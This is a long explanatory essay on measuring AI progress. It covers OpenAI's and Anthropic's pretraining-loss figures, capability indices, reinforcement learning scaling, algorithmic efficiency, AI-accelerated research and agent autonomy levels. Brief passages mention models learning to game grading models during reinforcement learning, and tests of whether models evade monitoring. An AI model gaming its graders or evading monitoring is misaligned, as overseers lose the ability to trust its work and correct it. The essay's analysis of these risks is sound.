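Pachocki reports log-perplexity, another name for loss, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. Code is more predictable than prose, so the values are well below Chinchilla's 1.94 and can't be compared with it. If the values use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%.

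| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | further "transformative capabilities", not specified |

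On this measure, OpenAI's models rose only from 37% with the first ChatGPT to 47% with the model that produced new mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that the breakthroughs began when the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects a comparable advance at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi accepts this account but doubts that it shows cause and effect, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. To isolate the effect of loss, OpenAI would have to give an older pretrained model the newest further training and test it on the same problems. Pachocki reports no such test, so the story about mathematics is weak evidence that lower loss caused the improvement.

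He has a better argument for tracking loss over many years. Models had largely mastered the tests of GPT-2's time by about GPT-4, and it would make little sense to give GPT-2 most modern ones, so no single benchmark covers the whole period. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. But Pachocki concedes four weaknesses:

1. Developers train on different data and measure loss on different text, which makes their figures hard to compare.
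2. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about.
3. It misses advances made outside pretraining. Written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.
4. Nobody knows the lowest loss possible on the test text.

Microsoft got around the first problem in one case by measuring its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test code, with OpenAI's permission. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token rises even if it predicts the whole text equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests that companies with different tokenizers report the loss per byte of text instead.

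The text used to measure prediction error matters even when comparing models from one company. Pachocki's record begins with GPT-3.5, and he notes that prediction error on code would be a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

The fourth weakness affects how to interpret any future gain. Suppose the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. This removes 23% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, and 55% if it is 0.65. Pachocki therefore expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in ability near the floor. He may be right, but his forecast is hard to test because almost any leap that follows a small reduction would fit some value of the floor.

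### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Ajeya Cotra also wrote the "biological anchors" forecast. The analysis fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

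The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model from November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' figures, gives that model's loss as 0.732. At the new rate, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's window in about February 2027.

The slow rate before 2026 is an average of two very different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then almost stopped falling until the steep drop in 2026. According to thezvi, there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a loss of 0.876, but no later model matched it until 2026.

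In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) argues that the stall explains most of the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On gw's account, the company then had plenty of unused computing power and quickly trained several larger models. This would bend the curve sharply without any new source of progress. gw doesn't claim to know that it happened this way, but thinks any more dramatic explanation has to improve on this one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

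Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

Anthropic's record provides a partial check. The company uses its own test text and units, and Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. By November 2026 an unreleased model had reached 0.225, an average fall of about 0.031 a year since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even between June 2026, when the loss was 0.250, and November, it fell only a little over three times as fast as in the first two years. Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 was about half of OpenAI's, which lends some support to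 gw's view that much of the bend in OpenAI's curve is specific to OpenAI.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different worry, that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi, who reports this, doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024 and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by almost 0.05 even if the model predicted the code equally well, which is enough to hide a real improvement after GPT-4. But the switch came almost two years before the bend, so it could have made the earlier line too flat without causing the later fall.

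A more direct reason to doubt the 2026 figures is that newer models may have trained on more code like OpenAI's. Loss on this sample would then fall faster than loss on text in general. The milder acceleration at Anthropic, on different text, suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

### How a capabilities index works

To compare loss with ability over several years, Kaplan needed a measure of ability that covers models with few tests in common. He used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, traces the method to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues. It relies on item response theory, a statistical technique for placing people who sat different exams on one scale. The theory gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D:

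expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Each benchmark has its own constant s, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With s = 1, a model one unit above that should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the available scores at once.

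Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy exam and 20% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard exam and scores 60%. With s = 1 for both exams, A's scores put the hard exam 3.6 units above the easy one. B's score puts B 1.8 units above A, so the formula predicts that B would score about 98% on the easy exam. With enough overlaps like this, the index can compare GPT-4 with a model released three years later.

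The scale's starting point and unit size are conventions. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and measures other models relative to it. Its estimates have margins of error, such as 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5, so a gap of two or three points between models may mean little. Ten points near the bottom of the scale may also not represent the same difference in ability as ten points near the top, because the assumed formula determines the spacing.

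Anthropic's version adds its own internal benchmarks. The two versions give similar scores for older models, with OpenAI's o3 at 149 on Anthropic's and about 147 on Epoch's, but Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's and 162.5 on Epoch's. Anthropic also tested Claude models with its best internal setup and OpenAI's models with a public one. Comparisons between the two companies are therefore unreliable, but comparisons within one company are much less affected.

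### Equal loss with unequal ability

Kaplan's main evidence against relying on loss comes from models that predict text about equally well but differ in ability. In this table, each company's losses are on its own scale, and the index scores are all from Anthropic's version:

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
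| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet is small enough to be measurement error, but the other differences are too large for that. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. The main change was much more reinforcement learning, which trained the later models to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

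In the smaller experiments, models with equal loss on the same training text had similar abilities. Those experiments compared models straight after pretraining, whereas Kaplan's index measures finished models. The two results are compatible if further training can make similar pretrained models very different.

The timing of progress also suggests that loss is an incomplete measure. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and companies turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss hardly changed during most of that period. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but according to 机器之心, METR found that the index's rise did not speed up to a similar degree.

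At Anthropic, the two measures have sped up by more similar amounts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports another study, in which METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That is broadly in line with Anthropic's loss, which fell about 1.7 times as fast after Claude 3.7 Sonnet as before it. However, the spacing of index scores is partly a convention, so a sevenfold change in one measure need not correspond to a sevenfold change in the other.

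Loss can also get worse without any decline in ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss on any text with a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Kaplan gives more realistic examples. A developer could change how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink at the end of pretraining, or train partly on some goal other than predicting the next token. Either change could raise the measured loss while leaving the finished model just as good.

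### What lower loss still contributes

Loss is still relevant to ability. In Kaplan's table, the fairest comparison for GPT-4.5 is GPT-4o, because neither model had the long reinforcement learning in reasoning that produced o1 and o3. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored ten points higher. The higher score of o3 shows how much training after pretraining can add, but not that better pretraining was worth nothing.

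Kaplan also accepts OpenAI's finding that, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This supports Pachocki's view more directly because it excludes the benefit of written reasoning, which loss does not measure. The effects of other further training remain.

Anthropic's models from June to November 2026 show the two measures improving together:

| Model | Loss | Index score |
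|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Models with lower loss also scored higher on ability, except that the unreleased August model scored 1.6 points below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss, a gap too small to mean much. But we can't tell from the table how much of the rise in ability came from pretraining, because Anthropic was presumably improving its other methods over the same months. The unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November as their loss fell by 0.013, but Claude Sonnet had earlier gained as many points with no change in loss.

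OpenAI's figures leave the same uncertainty. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index score rose by about 49 points. The first 22 points came by o3, and lower loss contributed almost nothing to them. The other 27 came as the loss fell from 0.902 to 0.761. Pretraining may account for a large part of those 27 points, but probably not all of them, because the training that follows pretraining also improved after o3.

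To separate the two causes, a company would have to give several pretrained models with different losses the same further training and compare the results. Anthropic came fairly close with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which entered further training in the same batch. Fable 5.2 had the lower loss and scored two points higher, as Pachocki would expect, but the difference is within the likely margin of error.

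Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A finished model with low loss is likely to be at least fairly capable, but one with higher loss could still be very capable. Even the lower bound depends on the training text, since the Apple team's C4 models stayed at chance in mathematics while their loss kept falling.

Pachocki would accept most of this. In his account, pretraining creates latent abilities that later techniques draw out, so a model with lower loss can become more capable after further training. The published figures are equally consistent with this account and with one in which further training adds new abilities. On either account, a model's loss does not determine what the finished model can do.

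### The proposed limit on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to argue for common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until researchers had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He adds that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss, and that they would turn to heavier reinforcement learning, in which flawed scoring can teach a model to misbehave. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with index scores for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI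 限速”倡议*, he also wants outside auditors inside the companies and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. Larsen and colleagues share several of his doubts and warn that better training methods would accumulate unused under a limit, allowing developers to catch up rapidly if it ended. They would still support a limit because it would provide more time.

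## Reinforcement learning, thinking time and better methods

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 index points while their loss barely changed, so most of that gain must have come from something other than more text and more connections. DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because the company built R1 from the same pretrained network as V3, mainly by adding reinforcement learning. Epoch AI gives V3, from December 2024, an index score of 133.1 and R1, from January 2025, a score of 139.7, and the margins of error don't overlap. Models without long reasoning had been improving by about six points a year, so DeepSeek gained about a year of progress without changing the network design or repeating the pretraining.

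### How a model learns from its own attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain mathematics problem about a quarter of the time, and the developer knows the answer. One round of reinforcement learning might go like this:

1. The model makes 16 attempts. The software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and scores the attempt 1 or 0. Say four are right.
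3. The program subtracts the average score of 0.25. A right attempt now counts +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.
4. The training software adjusts the parameters to make every token in the right attempts more likely, and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers.

The software then repeats this many thousands of times with other problems. For programming tasks, the checker runs the code against a set of tests. Nobody shows the model how to solve anything. Step 4 also rewards useless remarks that appear in correct attempts, but over many attempts, useful steps appear in correct ones more often, so it rewards them most.

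DeepSeek tried this on a pretrained model without first showing it worked examples of long reasoning. The model's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Pathways AI's *Glimpses of AI Progress* explains that rewarding only correct results taught the model to check its work, drop an idea and go back. R1 reasoned similarly when asked for a story, which suggests that the habit carries over to tasks that a program can't grade.

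It is less certain how far reinforcement learning carries over to other tasks. In *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025), Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that reinforcement learning could bring a model to expert level given the right feedback, but that researchers had shown this conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. Where no program can check the answer, developers can have another model grade it against a marking scheme, but the model in training may then learn to get high marks instead of doing the task well.

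The procedure also needs some successes to start from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of rounds. Every attempt then has the average score, so the software changes nothing. A model with better pretraining sometimes solves harder problems, so it has more successes to learn from.

### How reinforcement learning scales

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time comparing ways to do this training. Pretraining loss follows a power law, but their scores on unseen problems followed an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

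score = S + (A − S) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

S is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling and C is the compute spent. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If a model starts at 40% with a ceiling of 60% and B is 1, it reaches 50% when C equals M, 58.2% with ten times that compute and 59.8% with a hundred times. The last tenfold increase adds only 1.6 percentage points.

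Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a run and correctly predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000 processor-hours. Many design choices changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but others changed the ceiling, so a method that looks best in a short trial can do worse than others in a long one. A large mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than a model with 8 billion parameters, and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. More connections can therefore help a model during reinforcement learning even if their effect on its loss is small.

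The ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of problems, and a developer can change all three. Doing so may take a lot of computation. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model to estimate that a given gain in accuracy took twice as many orders of magnitude of computation in reinforcement learning as in answering. A gain that needs 100 times as much computation in answering would need 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning.

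Early increases in reinforcement learning needed little extra compute because developers started from so little. Using ten times as much adds 9% to a model's total training compute if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the pace of AI progress, predicted that the fast improvement of recent years would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending. Progress at Anthropic hadn't slowed by October 2026, when METR investigators looked for strong diminishing returns there and did not find them.

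### New abilities or old ones

Pachocki argues in OpenAI's post that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. If that is right, a model's abilities still come from its training text and connections.

Yue and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, models did better after reinforcement learning than before it. With enough attempts, often in the hundreds, the original models overtook them. A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen:

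| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average solved with one attempt | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average solved with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The training has made the model far more reliable on A, but the model no longer succeeds on B, which it used to do on rare occasions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the methods they tested mostly made existing lines of reasoning more likely and did not add new ones. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning did add new lines of reasoning.

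Two replies appeared within months. Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guesses at random a thousand times has a 63% chance of hitting the right one. When Wen and colleagues also required sound reasoning, the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the originals however many attempts were allowed. In *ProRL* (2025), a group at Nvidia argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles, and it learned to solve some problems that the original got wrong on every attempt.

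Reinforcement learning can in principle create new abilities as well as draw out existing ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero began with random moves and became better at chess and Go than any person without seeing a human game. But a language model needs pretraining to succeed often enough to learn, because random text practically never proves a theorem, while random moves sometimes win a game. After pretraining, learning one skill can make it possible to learn to solve a harder problem. It is therefore rather hard to separate eliciting an ability from creating one, and the experiments on small models can't show where today's strongest models fall between the two.

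The dispute matters less for independent operation than it might seem. A model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt was right. Making that success regular would give an unsupervised agent most of what it needs, whatever the improvement is called.

### Whether the successful attempts are data

Someone who believes that models improve by taking in data could reply, with some justification, that reinforcement learning is just more training data. In step 4, the software makes the tokens of a correct attempt more likely, as pretraining does with any passage of text. In a simpler version of the method, the developer keeps the correct attempts, discards the rest and trains the model on them as ordinary text. The model then learns from a growing body of text, though it wrote that text itself.

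The new text, however, adds far less outside information than human writing does. The model produced it from what its parameters already held, so only the score comes from outside. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, even for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model passes 1% of the time. The same amount of human writing would contain about 28,000 bits of detail that a model with Chinchilla's loss could not predict. Most of that detail is irrelevant to any given task, whereas the score bears directly on what the developer wants.

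The original claim holds only if "data" includes practice. Practice data is limited by the supply of tasks with trustworthy checks and the compute to attempt them, and adding another trillion web pages of human text would increase neither. The number of connections stays the same throughout.

### Thinking time

Reinforcement learning also changed how much computation goes into an answer. A network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so a model that must answer immediately has to choose the first token of its answer in a single pass through its layers. If it writes out its reasoning first, each token adds another pass, and later passes can use the intermediate results it has already written. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer generates about a hundred times as many tokens as one that answers directly. The software can also run many attempts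 in parallel and choose among them.

OpenAI published an early measurement in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), when it announced o1. These are scores on the 2024 AIME:

| Model and computation per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without long reasoning | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a trained scoring program | 93% |

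With 64 times the computation, errors fell from 26% to 17%. The result in the last row used a scoring program as well as more attempts, so it isn't strictly on the same curve. OpenAI also varied how long o1 reasoned in a single attempt. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation, so each further gain of a few points required multiplying the computation.

Models that already reason at length seem to gain less from additional computation, at least on broad measures. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models, which use more computation on each answer. On Epoch AI's index, the Pro version scores 0.3 points higher than the standard version for GPT-5, 2.1 points higher for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points higher for GPT-5.5. All three differences are within the margins of error.

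Unlike the other sources of ability, which developers pay for once during training, thinking time costs them money every time somebody uses the model. Its effect is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning taught models to use long reasoning well. GPT-4o would probably not have matched o1 if OpenAI had just let it write for longer.

### The faster pace since 2024

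This history fits Epoch AI's finding that progress on its index accelerated by 90% starting in April 2024. It also fits the faster progress of reasoning models, which have raised the record by 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024, compared with six points for models without long reasoning. thezvi interprets OpenAI's losses as showing that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and from training after pretraining.

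The evidence for the acceleration itself looks solid. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* prepared the data in four ways, and its main conclusions held each time. One way counted only the main numbered releases, and another filled in the days between records so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

Its cause is less clear. The fitted turning point, April 2024, is five months before the first reasoning model was released. But such estimates are never exact, and growth in a separate measure, the length of task models can complete, sped up by 40% in October. The figure of six points a year is also based only on record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The two rates therefore come largely from different periods, and any other improvement after 2024 would widen the gap between them.

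### Measuring better methods

Researchers gather such improvements under the heading of algorithmic efficiency. If this year's methods reach last year's level of performance with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Nobody can afford to retrain every old model with new methods, so the estimates come from statistics. In simplified form, a researcher collects models with known compute and release dates and fits

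score = k × log₁₀(compute) + g × years + constant

Here k is the gain in score from ten times the compute, and g is the gain in a year with the same compute. If k is 10 points and g is 7.8, a developer can reach the same score a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, because 10^(7.8/10) is about 6.

The best-known early estimate is by Ho and colleagues (2024), who used the losses of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, as MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) recounts. They also judged that growth in compute had contributed even more to progress over that period than better methods had.

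A later estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale of capability without using compute or dates, so the relationship they were looking for was not built into the scale. They then compared capability with compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, which has the same title, the same capability needed about six times less training compute each year. The two estimates differ partly because the 2024 study measured loss, which misses most of what reinforcement learning adds, whereas the later study used benchmark scores of finished models, which include it.

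MIRI's own figure, for models from 2023 to 2025, is 16 to 60 times a year, but it measures something different, namely how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The developers of both are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a huge advance. The objection is good if the aim is to measure the best methods available, but weaker if the aim is to predict how soon others can catch up with a leading model.

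All these estimates share the weakness of crediting "algorithms" with any gains that the compute figures don't explain, including those from better training text and practice tasks written by specialists. Some of the sixfold gain could fairly be credited to data instead.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues examined the improvements that supposedly made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important ones by removing them from small models, and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Published results on others accounted for less than another tenfold, leaving more than 99% of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

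Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Before the transformer, language models commonly used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the largest models, they could account for a gain of about 6,900 times, most of it from the switch to transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on their work, adds the Chinchilla correction of 2022, which fixed the one big mistake developers had made in setting up their transformers.

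If a method halves the compute needed at 10^20 operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in operations, then it reduces the compute needed at 10^24 operations by a factor of 32. A developer who adopted the method but stayed at 10^20 operations would gain only a factor of two. The remaining factor of 16 requires both the method and the larger scale, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

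### How little compute the 2026 models used

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. As evidence, he disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a figure companies normally keep secret. Outside estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

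GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, so 10^26 is still about 300 times as much. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10^25, counting active parameters. Training compute has grown a great deal since 2020, but more slowly than people expected. Transformer calculated in 2025 that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pretraining alone if OpenAI had kept to its earlier trend. A year later, Anthropic was training some of the most capable models in the world with less than a tenth of that.

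Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that compute is a poorer guide to which models are at the frontier than outsiders had assumed. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he now favours applying regulation from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold the company used to support. He also expects faster progress as AI takes over more of the research into methods, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

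### AI research done by AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR's staff were less sure about broader ones. For the assessment, they spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal records, including test scores of unreleased models and figures on training compute and efficiency, and held about 15 interviews.

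The most concrete evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. It judged that most of the acceleration by October 2026 probably came from AI doing research and development, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

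AI was mostly helping people, not replacing them. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and has played some part in over 90%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

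Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress can be compatible. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest no faster, the whole goes about twice as fast. The rest could include waiting for experiments to finish. The staff may also have overestimated, and METR calls such reports hard to interpret.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index leans towards tasks that a program can check, where reinforcement learning helps most. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again just before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a model had become.

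Outsiders can't weigh these points because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that McCandlish acknowledged the difficulty but said that details of what drives the speed-up would give others a road map for going faster. He also agreed with many of the conclusions and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the work. For outsiders, the evidence that the index has been rising faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration.

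### Why scale and method are hard to separate

Progress in methods still depends on computing power, because researchers find better methods by training models. The figure of 10^26 operations is for training a model, and presumably leaves out the experiments and failed runs that came before it. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Large training runs and the search for better methods use the same chips. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a single run of 10^27 operations would have occupied around half of them for three months. Answering users' questions took perhaps 44% of its computing power, so a run of that size would have left almost nothing for experiments. A company that trains a smaller model frees chips for finding better methods. Its next model may then seem to have improved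 with little help from scale, even though the company used more computing power in total than ever before.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model AI progress with investment in compute also producing better algorithms. Compute and the length of task that AI agents can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given these steady rates, the model implies that progress, including improvements in method, is proportional to the growth of compute and would slow if that growth slowed. The model assumes that better software alone cannot drive runaway progress.

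Anthropic's progress doubled without a matching acceleration in training compute, which is some evidence against this view. It isn't a refutation, because METR's public findings don't cover how much the company increased its spending on experiments or on running the AI systems that now do part of the research. Those systems also need chips, so a company that hands more of its research to AI still depends on compute to find better methods.

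## What independent operation means and how it is measured

The argument's last two steps are that greater ability leads to longer unaided work, and that longer unaided work leads to independent operation. Both are hard to assess because "autonomous" can mean several things.

### Ability, permission and other kinds of independence

A model operates independently when nobody directs, corrects or approves its steps. This is separate from its ability. If two copies of a model have the same tools, but one must ask a person before every step and the other may act at once, they are equally able and only the second operates independently. Both will produce much the same work if the person approves everything without looking, but if the person catches mistakes, the supervised copy will finish some tasks that the other gets wrong. Its success rate is then a poor guide to how it would do alone.

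How long a system runs is a poor measure of how difficult its work is. A thermostat can run very reliably for years without anyone approving its decisions to turn on the heating, but it does one simple thing. An agent can run all night just because it keeps repeating a command that fails.

Independent operation also depends on reliability. An agent that completes a task half the time has some ability, but whether anyone can leave it unsupervised depends on the consequences of its failures. The agent can try again after a failure if a program can check the result, but the first mistake in sending a payment or deleting old files may be permanent.

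In all these cases a person chose the goal. An agent told to repair a program may decide to write a new test or look something up, but it does so to reach the goal it was given. Deciding what is worth doing is a further kind of independence. A company could allow this today by telling an agent to find something useful to do, though a weak model would probably choose badly.

### Autonomy as a design choice

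Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's autonomy as a decision its developer makes, separate from what the agent is capable of. They define five levels by the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together |
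| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except when it is stuck or needs consent for a risky step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch and stop it |

Only the observer level fully meets the definition of independent operation. A developer can move a programming agent from the approver level to the observer level by turning off the setting that makes it ask before running certain commands. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and training the model on more data wouldn't change the setting.

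The levels don't measure an agent's ability. The owner of a thermostat is an observer, even though a thermostat only switches the heating on and off. Ability does affect which level makes sense, because a user who has to correct every second step gains nothing from becoming an observer. To find out how difficult a task an agent can complete alone, researchers have to give it permission to act and then vary the difficulty.

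### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed rating agents by the length of task they can complete, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The 50% time horizon is the length at which an agent has an estimated 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

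1. Researchers collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score.
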